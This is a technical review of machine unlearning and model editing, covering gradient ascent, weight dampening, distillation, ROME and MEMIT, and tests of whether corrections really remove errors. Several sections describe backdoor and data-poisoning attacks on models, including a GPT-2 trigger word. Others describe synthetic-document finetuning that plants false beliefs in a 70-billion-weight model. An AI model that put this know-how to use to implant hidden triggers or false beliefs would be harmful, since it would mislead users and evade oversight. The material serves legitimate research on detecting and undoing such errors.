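Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, used small image classifiers to test ascent, both alone and alternated with training steps on the retained data. They compared the predictions of 100 adjusted models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. With only ten random images to forget, some ascent runs seemed to succeed, but the researchers could identify the right learning rate and stopping time only after seeing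 the results. In one favourable case, the alternating version worked for removing 0.2 per cent of the data, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

They also explain why the two halves of the method conflict. If the records to forget resemble the retained ones, retraining without them changes little, but ascent degrades what the model learned from both groups. They prove that in a logistic regression, for some sizes of forget set, the combined method moves away from the retrained model from the start, so leaving the original model unchanged would be better.

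For language models, *negative preference optimization* weakens ascent as it takes effect. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give its loss for a text to forget as

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to the text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the effect fades. With β = 1, the update is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

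2p / (p + p₀).

This factor is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀. Once the text is a hundred times less likely, the factor is 2/101, so the push is about 2 per cent of its original strength.

Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that such a loss specifies what should become less likely but not what the model should output instead. The probability may move to another wording of the same error. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models adjusted by ascent or negative preference optimization stopped producing the target text but still gave its content in other words. An operator who has made "the part costs £40" unlikely should therefore also ask the model for the price in other ways.

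Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method adds a rule to stop when, for most tokens in the text, the original token is no longer clearly more probable than the model's best alternatives. If each of 18 tokens in a 20-token text has a probability of at most 0.5, the chance of reproducing the whole text is at most 0.5¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. This limit applies only to exact repetition, so the model may still paraphrase the text.

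### Shrinking selected weights

Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method that removed the white-patch poison in Goel and colleagues' tests, takes no gradient steps. It computes an importance Fᵢ of each weight for the forget set and Rᵢ for the retain set, and then applies

θᵢ ← θᵢ × min(λRᵢ/Fᵢ, 1), if Fᵢ > αRᵢ.

The operator chooses α, which controls how many weights the method shrinks, and λ, which controls how much it shrinks them. In the fitted line, the slope's importance for a row is x², which measures how strongly the prediction responds to the slope. This importance is 16 for the bad row and averages 14/3 for the sound rows, a ratio of 3.4. If α is below 3.4 and λ is 1, the method shrinks the slope from 3.6 to 1.05.

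That overshoots the reference because this method moves weights towards zero regardless of their correct values. It suits weights that would have been close to zero without the bad records.

### A feature found only in the bad record

Suppose the table also records whether each reading came from a handheld meter. The feature z is 1 for the bad row and 0 for the other three, and the model becomes

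y = wx + vz.

Training on all four rows now gives w = 2 and v = 12, which fits every row exactly, including the bad one (2 × 4 + 12 = 20). The error affects v instead of the slope. For x = 5, the model predicts 10 for an ordinary meter, which is correct, but 22 for a handheld one.

The operator deletes the bad row and trains further on the rest. The retain set's gradient for v is

−Σz(y − wx − vz) = 0,

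because z is 0 in every remaining row. The slope is already right, so its gradient is zero as well. Further training therefore changes nothing, however long it runs. Tests on ordinary readings would show a perfect model, and the wrong answer would come back with the next handheld reading. A model retrained from zero would have v = 0 and predict 10 in both cases. The same zero gradient that preserves the error in the old model keeps it out of the new one.

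Gradient ascent doesn't help either. The model fits the bad row exactly, so the gradient of that row's loss is also zero. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove more generally that if a model fits all its training data exactly, any step built from the loss gradients of the forget and retain sets leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds.

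Real networks often fit their training data almost exactly, and the small gradients that remain can have large and unpredictable effects. If training had stopped at v = 11.9, the bad row's gradient for v would be −0.1. The second-derivative step divides this gradient by λ alone, since v has no effect on the retain set. With λ = 0.01, the step moves v to 1.9, and with λ = 0.001, to about −88.

Damping does solve this example. The weight v has an importance of 1 for the bad row and 0 for the others, so the method sets v to zero. If α is above 3.4, the slope stays at 2.

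Another solution, from Block and colleagues, is to find the smallest weights that still fit the retain set. Their method allows only changes that, at least to a first approximation, leave the predictions for retained records unchanged. In the example, only v can change under that condition, and its smallest value is 0. They prove that the method is exact for linear models.

They trained a small neural network on points from the curve y = sin(x) mixed with bad points at y = 1.5, then adjusted the model and measured its greatest distance from the curve. After 1,000 passes through the data, the median distance was 0.84 with their method, 1.58 with further training on the retain set, which had trouble moving the model away from the bad points, and 1,700 with gradient ascent. Even 0.84 is large for a curve that runs between −1 and 1, so the best of the three methods did not remove the error completely.

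### Eight methods against poisoned data

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, carried out the broadest test of whether such methods correct behaviour. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, on 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. In most tests they poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of the training data in one of four ways:

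- **Indiscriminate poisoning** alters images so that the trained model makes more mistakes on everything.
- **Targeted poisoning** alters images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image.
- **Backdoor poisoning** teaches GPT-2 to give a wrong answer whenever a review contains a trigger word. They used "Disney", which appeared in 355 training reviews.
- **Gaussian poisoning** adds random noise that barely affects the model's accuracy but leaves a measurable trace in it.

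Pawelczyk and colleagues then gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of the listed records, which they call "untraining", and removing a whole behaviour of which those records are examples. These goals are the same when the list is complete, so undiscovered poisoned records cannot explain why the methods failed.

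The eight methods included further training, ascent, the combined method and damping, in the forms described above. A fifth added random noise to each step of further training. Two others changed only the last three layers; one trained them further, and the other started them again from random weights. The eighth, SCRUB, trained a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set.

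The table gives results for ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images. The last column comes from the Gaussian-noise test explained below, in which complete removal would give 1 per cent.

| Method | Accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning (%) | Gaussian-poisoned images detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| Further training on the retain set | 87.7 | 2.8 |
| Further training with added noise | 10 | 1.5 |
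| Further training, last three layers only | 71.2 | 2.7 |
| Last three layers retrained from random weights | 49.9 | 2.6 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | not listed |
| Ascent combined with further training | 10 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 1.8 |
| Full retraining | 89.2 | 1.0 |

Further training recovered most of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning. The effect was greater with 1,250 poisoned images, where accuracy rose from 69.6 to 86.7 per cent. The same method had little or no effect on targeted poisoning. The targeted image was still misclassified, even though the model's general accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained one. An operator who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the repair had nearly succeeded, because a single image hardly changes an average over 10,000 test images.

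Adjusting the last three layers made the effects of indiscriminate poisoning worse, and three methods left the model no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. Gradient ascent did weaken targeted and Gaussian poisoning in ResNet-18, but it also lowered accuracy substantially. In the Gaussian test, the classifier was 62.1 per cent accurate, against 89.9 per cent for a retrained one.

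No method removed all the kinds of poison, and success with one model did not predict success with another. Retraining the last layers reduced Gaussian poisoning in a GPT-2 that chose between two labels. It failed against the trigger word in a GPT-2 that wrote its answer as text, probably because resetting those layers badly damaged the model's ability to generate text. Damping failed the Gaussian test at every setting tried. It had succeeded in earlier work, and Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks, which would be more effective for an adversary than a visible patch.

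### The Gaussian-noise test

The noise test detects influence that does not show up in ordinary answers. The tester adds a separate vector of random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε, to each of several hundred training inputs and saves the noise. After training and unlearning, the tester takes the clean version of each input and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input's pixels. This shows which changes to the pixels would most increase the loss. The score is

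I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

which measures how far g lines up with the saved noise. If the model never learned from that noise, g and ξ are independent and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noise influenced the weights, the mean moves away from 0.

In one run with 750 poisoned images, the mean score was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away after further training with added noise, a reduction of about a third. Chance alone would typically move the mean of 750 scores by about 0.04, so the remaining shift of 0.23 is clear evidence that the poisoned images still influence the model.

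The percentages in the table express the same result for single images. The tester sets a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 per cent of noise vectors the model was not trained on, then counts how many of the saved vectors it flags. For a model free of the noise, that is also 1 per cent. For the original ResNet-18 it was 2.8 per cent, which is weak evidence about any one image but strong evidence about the whole set.

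Creating the noise takes about half a minute for ResNet-18 and a minute for GPT-2, whereas creating indiscriminate poison takes about a week. However, the tester has to add the noise before training, so the test can compare unlearning methods in advance but cannot check a model already trained without it. Because the test measures the influence of harmless noise, a model could also pass and still respond to a trigger, so an operator has to test for the harmful behaviour separately. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the score as one of its measures, with a noise variance of 0.062 instead of the 0.32 that Pawelczyk and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

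### Why membership tests missed the failure

Researchers have usually checked unlearning with a *membership test*, which predicts whether a record was in the training data. The simplest version classifies a record as training data if the model's loss (a measure of its error) on that record is below a cut-off, since models tend to have lower loss on data they were trained on. Researchers count the unlearning as a success if the test can no longer distinguish the unlearned records from records that were never used in training.

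Most of the eight methods did well on this test. But when the cut-off allowed only 1 per cent of false alarms, the test could hardly identify the poisoned records even before unlearning. Its success rate was already close to chance, so a similar rate afterwards is not evidence that the poison was removed. A tester should always run a test on the uncorrected model first, because a test that cannot detect the error there cannot show whether a correction worked.

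Loss on the bad records is also a poor guide to what the model learned from them. A picture of a frog with faint noise added is still easy to recognise as a frog, so a model that never trained on it would also have low loss on it. Triantafillou and colleagues add that when the aim is to remove a behaviour, even an accurate membership test measures the wrong thing. The test may detect none of the listed records in a model that learned the same behaviour from other records.

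Poisoning avoids this problem because its effects appear on other inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", describes the poisoning experiments as valuable because they test whether the behaviour has gone, not only whether the model avoids repeating certain outputs.

### Two explanations for the failure

Pawelczyk and colleagues' first explanation is that poisoned data moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so undoing its effect takes more steps than the budget allows. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on features from a ResNet-18 and removed either 384 poisoned records or 384 random clean ones. Removing the poisoned records required a much larger change in the weights.

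Their second explanation is that poison can move the weights in a direction that clean data does not affect, in which case training on clean data cannot move them back. They checked this with a linear regression on 10,000 artificial records, comparing 1,000 poisoned records with 3,200 clean ones whose removal required an equally large change to the weights. For the poisoned records, the steps from further training were almost at right angles to the change needed.

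The weight v in the meter example is the extreme case, where the retain set's gradient has no component in the required direction. More computation helps only when the problem is the distance the weights must move, not the direction. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would eventually bring v close to zero. But with the settings Pawelczyk and colleagues used for further training, ten passes in batches of 128 images would shrink such a weight by only about 2 per cent.

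Neither explanation fully accounts for the results. The direct test of the second explanation used indiscriminate poison, the kind that further training largely corrected in ResNet-18. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that a method has to use gradients from the poisoned records themselves, but Block and colleagues prove that those gradients can vanish too.

### Small models and later tests

Both models are small by current standards, and the way they were trained limits how far the results apply. ResNet-18 went through its training data 100 times and GPT-2 went through the reviews ten times, so each poisoned record could affect the weights repeatedly. A large language model may be trained on a false document only once or twice during its main training. The resulting error might be shallower and easier to undo, or it might be spread over more weights, and these experiments cannot show which.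 Pawelczyk and colleagues also gave the attackers unusual freedom by putting no limit on how much the indiscriminate attack could alter an image. The targeted attack was less reliable and worked on only about 30 of the 100 test images they tried, so the finding that it persists is based only on those.

Later work supports the finding that the result depends on the type of error. *MUBox* (2025) tested methods on poisoned data that the operator had fully identified. After an attack that mislabelled some images, seven methods restored the accuracy of the affected class. Results against triggers were much less consistent. The paper also shows why a tester needs the retrained reference as a baseline. Retrained models assigned about 10 per cent of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, because 10 per cent of the test images really belonged to it.

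*RapidUn* (2025) runs the test on language models, with triggers in about a tenth of the training text. All the unlearning methods it compares change only a small LoRA correction and leave the original weights fixed. Its retrained reference starts from a clean copy of the model saved before the poisoning. This setup matches a company that adapts a bought-in model to its own faulty documents, and such a company can discard the correction and train another. The test is less informative about errors from the model's main training, for which no clean copy exists.

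Unlearned models can also differ from retrained ones when none of the training data was poisoned. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that small, deliberately chosen changes to the forgotten inputs can reveal this difference.

### Distilling the adjusted model into fresh weights

If the old weights still hold what the operator wanted to remove, the operator can transfer the wanted behaviour to new weights through *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first make the teacher unlearn an ability, then distil the teacher into a student with random weights.

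One experiment shows why changing a model's outputs is not enough. Researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the first to copy the second's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean text, the first learned the language much faster, so its weights had kept something that its outputs did not show. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

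In the meter example, a student starts with w = 0 and v = 0 and is trained to match the teacher's predictions for ordinary readings. It learns w = 2, and v stays at 0 because nothing in those readings changes it. But if the distillation inputs included handheld readings, the uncorrected teacher would predict 22 at x = 5 and the student would learn v = 12. The operator therefore has to suppress the bad behaviour in the teacher first, at least on the inputs used for distillation.

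Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as retraining. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the teacher's weights only partly before the student starts to learn:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN,

where N is random noise, β scales it, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (an entirely new start). In the meter example, with α = 0.6 and no noise, the student begins with w = 0.8 and v = 4.8. Distillation on ordinary readings restores w to 2 but leaves v at 4.8, so at x = 5 the student predicts 14.8 for a handheld reading. This is better than 22 but still well above 10. A larger α removes more of the error and requires more training to repair the rest of the model.

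In the experiments with languages and arithmetic, models treated with UNDO at the strongest settings resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the treatment took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation as retraining. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, which may matter more than the saving in computation. Retraining works only if someone has found the bad records throughout the data, whereas UNDO needs only enough examples to suppress the behaviour in the teacher and can use unlabelled text for the rest of the process.

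UNDO gave weaker results when Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made language model with about 2 billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. They suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training did. In the arithmetic tests, the student also resisted relearning less well when the first unlearning step had produced a teacher with damaged wanted skills and some remaining unwanted ones.

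All these tests removed broad abilities, such as a language or multiplication, rather than a false fact or a poisoned trigger. A trigger is a particular risk because a teacher that still responds to it will pass that response on to the student whenever the trigger appears in the distillation text. Subliminal learning is also a risk when the student is a partly damaged copy of its teacher, because the two models are then closely related.

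## Changing one wrong belief inside a language model

An operator may know which statement a model gets wrong, and the right answer, without knowing which training records taught it the error. Model editing requires only the statement and its correction. Suppose training has taught an assistant the false claim that Harlow Paper doesn't deliver on Fridays. An edit can make the assistant say that Harlow does deliver on Fridays. It is harder to also change the advice that depends on this fact, so that the assistant recommends ordering by Wednesday instead of Tuesday. If the edit changes the answer but not the advice, it hasn't changed the model's *belief*, which here means what its answers and actions consistently agree with.

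### A layer as a table of keys and values

The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change a model's *feed-forward layers*, which process each position in a text separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, based ROME on the hypothesis that one weight matrix in such a layer, W, works like a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the *key*, goes in, and another list v, the *value*, comes out:

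v = Wk.

When the model processes the name "Space Needle", the key at the name's last token identifies the subject. The value adds properties of that subject, such as its city, to the running total from which the model computes its answer. All the keys share the same weights, unlike the rows of a database, so changing one entry can change others.

ROME makes an edit in three steps:

1. **Find the key k\*.** It places the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token.
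2. **Find the value v\*.** It searches for an output of the layer that would make the model give the new answer. The search penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. **Change the matrix** so that k\* produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one. The difference v\* − Wk\* is the change the operator wants in the output, and Λ is that change divided by a number that gives it the right size. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text (ROME uses a sample of Wikipedia), so C records which directions keys usually take. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Ŵ changes the outputs for ordinary keys less than any other matrix that gives exactly v\* for k\*.

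On a test with 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, give the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

### An edit in two dimensions

Two numbers per key are enough to show how far an edit spreads, although real keys contain thousands. Suppose the layer outputs a single score. A positive score favours "Harlow doesn't deliver on Fridays" and a negative one favours "Harlow delivers on Fridays". The weights are W = (10, 10), and C is the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged.

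The name "Harlow Paper" produces the key (1, 0) and a score of 10. The operator wants −10, so Λ = −20 and

Ŵ = (10, 10) − 20 × (1, 0) = (−10, 10).

Other keys change in proportion to their overlap with (1, 0).

| Words in the question | Key | Score before | Score after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harlow Paper" | (1, 0) | 10 | −10 | 100% |
| "our paper supplier" | (0.6, 0.8) | 14 | 2 | 60% |
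| "the stationery order" | (0, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When a user mentions Harlow by name, the assistant now gives the right answer. When a user asks about "our paper supplier", the score moves by 12 but stays positive, so the assistant still gives the wrong answer. A question about when to place the stationery order produces a key that the edit does not affect, so the assistant still says Tuesday. An operator who tested only a question that names Harlow would conclude that the edit had worked.

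In a real model, C is not the identity. If it had 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, meaning that the two numbers in a key tend to rise together, the edited weights would be (−10, 20). The score for "our paper supplier" would fall only to 10, and the score for the stationery order would rise to 20, making the wrong advice stronger. Protecting the outputs for ordinary keys can therefore leave the answers to related questions uncorrected or make them worse.

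MEMIT handles many edits together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give its change to a layer as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the wanted changes, and C₀ is C scaled to set how much weight the old facts get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME enforces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds a least-squares compromise between new facts and old ones. With C₀ as the identity, the Harlow edit would give Δ = (−10, 0) and move the score from 10 to 0, half of the wanted change. A smaller C₀ would lower the score further.

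MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, produced the new answer for 96.7 per cent of direct questions and 89.7 per cent of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the model produced only 21.0 per cent of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 per cent.

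### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Both methods used *causal tracing* to select the layers to edit. The researcher adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer produces the answer, then restores the model's internal state at one layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that the layer carries the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and for most layers the tracing result and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result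 raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing added little even when the aim was to erase a fact, the task for which its location would seem to matter most.

ROME worked well at every layer tested except the last, even layers where tracing found no sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Layers can also compensate for one another, which makes ablation results hard to interpret and suggests that a model can reach the same answer by several routes. If so, an edit can succeed while the old fact remains elsewhere in the model. The experiments covered only short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion weights.

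Later researchers instead looked inside the edited models. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared four editing methods in two models and found a similar pattern across them. Attention layers in the middle and later parts of the network raised the score of the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together lowered the score of the old one. A lower score could mean that the old fact is gone or that it is still stored but suppressed.

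### One mask that reverses many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made thousands of edits from the CounterFact collection, each replacing a model's original answer with a false one, such as "krypton" for what Marie Curie discovered. They then trained a single *mask* to restore the original answers. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Each zero in the mask sets the corresponding edited weight to zero, rather than restoring its value from before the edit.

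The researchers trained the mask on 3,000 ROME edits until the models returned to their old answers. Training also penalised the mask for having too many zeros and for moving the model's other outputs away from the original model's. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, which edits facts in batches, they trained on 1,000 edits, tested on another 1,000, and masked one of the edited layers. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one.

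| Model | Weights set to zero, ROME | Unseen ROME edits reversed | Weights set to zero, MEMIT | Unseen MEMIT edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 10.0% of the layer | 82% | 4.5% of the layer | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the models preferred the old answer after at most 1.7 per cent of ROME edits. The mask also repaired some of the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL's general ability. Editing had raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

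Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the same layer normally pushed towards the original one. Later attention layers then gave this signal so much weight that it outweighed the old answer. The mask removed most of this excess attention. With the mask in place during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

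### Could the mask have supplied the old answers?

The reversals show suppression only if the old answers came from the model rather than the mask. The mask's training rewarded those answers directly, and a mask for GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, enough to store a good deal of information, so success on the 3,000 training edits is weak evidence of suppression.

The 1,700 edits left out of the mask's training are a better test. But they cover the same ten relations as the training edits, such as a person's native language, and the old answers repeat. The training edits have only 236 different old answers, and the test edits have 204. A mask that made the common answers more likely in general could reverse many edits without recovering any particular fact.

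To check this, the researchers applied the ROME mask to 1,000 edits from ten other relations. It reversed 77 per cent of them in GPT-2 XL, a result that stored answers cannot easily explain. The 59 per cent reversed in LLaMA-3.2 is less convincing, because a model that had lost both the old and the new answer might still prefer the old one about half the time.

They also counted how often the masked model's most probable next word matched the original model's. On unseen ROME edits, it matched in 66 to 77 per cent of cases. This test is stricter than comparing two answers, but the original GPT-2 XL gave its old answers an average probability of only 4.5 per cent, so in many cases the matching word may not have been the old answer.

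On average, the edits had changed the weights that the mask sets to zero only about a tenth as much as the matrix as a whole, so the mask does more than cancel the largest changes. It may work partly by making a change of its own.

The best evidence comes from a comparison that involved no training. The researchers zeroed the 30 per cent of weights that an edit had changed most, choosing them without any information about the old answer. This reversed over 90 per cent of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. The two-number layer shows how this can happen. Zeroing the edited weight turns (−10, 10) into (0, 10), so the score for "Harlow Paper" becomes 0 and the layer no longer favours either answer. If other layers contribute +3 towards the original error, the assistant repeats it.

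Most of these edits are therefore best described as suppression. The case for excess attention as the cause is weaker. The drop from 98 to 38 per cent shows that ROME relies heavily on the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded without them. Disabling a tenth of a layer could also hinder editing for other reasons. Testing a random mask of the same size would help rule these out.

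### Questions that need two steps

An edit also has to change conclusions that depend on the corrected fact. To test this, researchers change a woman's citizenship, for example, and then ask the model, "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" The model must first work out the country, known as the *bridge*, and then recall its head of state.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, report that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5 per cent of direct questions but only 12.5 per cent of questions that required two to four steps of reasoning. Their method traces which connections in the network a multi-step question uses and trains small LoRA corrections to only those connections. It raised accuracy to 49.0 per cent on multi-step questions and 73.9 per cent on direct ones.

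One cause of the failure is that a model tends to find the answer to the first step in earlier layers and look up the second fact in later ones. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited GPT-J at different depths and found that no single layer suited both positions of the edited fact in the chain. With the edit at layer 5, the model correctly answered 28.3 per cent of two-step questions when the edited fact came first and 3.9 per cent when it came second. At layer 20, the figures were 3.3 and 10.0 per cent.

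Putting the same edit into six layers raised the average from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. However, the model still preferred the original, correct answer for only 17.0 per cent of similar subjects, down from 76.3 per cent, so an operator who corrected one fact this way would make the model wrong about many others.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied *fine-tuning*, further training on a small set of examples, and found a different cause. A model fine-tuned on a person's new citizenship named the new country when asked directly, but often gave the old country's head of state when asked for the head of state of "the country she is a citizen of". The error came from the model's internal state at the end of that phrase. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 per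 cent afterwards. When Shi replaced it with the original model's state on reading the new country's name, accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent, so the model could still name a country's head of state but had been starting from the wrong country.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, makes the right starting state a goal of training. It minimises

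L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep).

L_LM is the ordinary training loss on the new statement. L_read measures the distance between the state at the end of the bridge phrase and the original model's state on reading the new country's name. L_keep penalises changes in the state at the end of that phrase when it refers to other people, and w weights the last two terms. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 213 two-step questions in which the edited fact supplied the bridge. CaKE, an earlier method, adds multi-step practice questions to the training data.

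| Method | Two-step questions correct | Similar facts still correct | Unrelated facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

With LEGIBLE, the model combined new facts more reliably than it had combined its original ones, and the same was true of a model with 14 billion weights. The side effects are still large, since a third of the similar facts that the model had known came out wrong. Three models edited with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT that avoids directions used by ordinary keys, kept 93 to 99 per cent of similar and unrelated facts and answered 46 to 53 per cent of the two-step questions. But they answered only 2 to 12 per cent when the question did not name the subject of the edited fact and the model had to work it out first, which is the "our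 paper supplier" problem from the two-number example.

LEGIBLE also qualifies the finding about causal tracing, because knowing where a model uses a fact can guide an edit even if knowing where the fact seems to be stored does not. Shi chose the layer where the model finishes using the bridge, and aligning the state there worked better than aligning it where that use begins.

### What else should change

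Two-step tests assume that someone knows which other answers a correction should affect. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that researchers have not settled this. They took their goal from *belief revision*, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new, and expect an edited model to stay logically consistent. The paper lists twelve open problems about how to define the task, how to test it, and whether language models have editable beliefs. One is that the consequences of many edits are unknown. Another is that some claims used in tests, such as that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, are too imprecise to have clear consequences.

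Even the Harlow correction raises such questions. The ordering advice should change, and the rule against scheduling Friday deliveries should go unless there is another reason for it. It is less clear whether Harlow's drivers work on Fridays, because a courier might make the deliveries.

Correcting an error is easier to define than inserting an invented fact, because the result can in principle be compared with the model that training on the correct record would have produced. An operator who can't afford to train that model has to list the important consequences of the correction by hand and test them one at a time.

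### Training on documents that assume the correction

A developer can also train the model on text that describes the consequences of the new belief. In *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports that treat the new belief as true, and the developer trains the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt that asserted the new belief.

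They started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new claim was true, including its background and implications. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a LoRA correction on the mixture for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. All 24 claims were false, ranging from plausible recent events to a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square.

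Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** They gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. If the model believed that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
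- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal state, and checked how these classified the new claim.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often establishing one aspect of a claim without the rest. With a system prompt, the model applied the claim well in related tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged, and its internal state still marked the claim as false. Models trained on documents usually passed all three kinds of test, except on claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

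This is mildly encouraging for someone correcting an error, because a true statement should fit the rest of what the model has learned. Correction would be hard if the training data repeated the error so widely that the truth now conflicts with what the model has learned. The scores leave out ambiguous answers, so they may overstate how consistently a model applies a new belief.

### When training continues

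Developers often train a model further after correcting it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The main tests used fine-tuning data made up of general reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate from 93.23 to 50.45 per cent on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. On CounterFact, where an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one, the success rate for the same combination fell from 99.1 to 52.4 per cent. The old answer was therefore again the more probable one in nearly half the cases.

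Some edits survived fine-tuning. The success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J fell only from 99.1 to 98.74 per cent after all the model's weights were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning only the layers that the edit had not changed removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, as expected if an edit depends on how later layers handle its signal. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores edits in directions that ordinary text doesn't use, which later training can alter without penalty. This explanation requires the new data to use those directions, because training would otherwise leave them unchanged, as it did the weight for the handheld meter.

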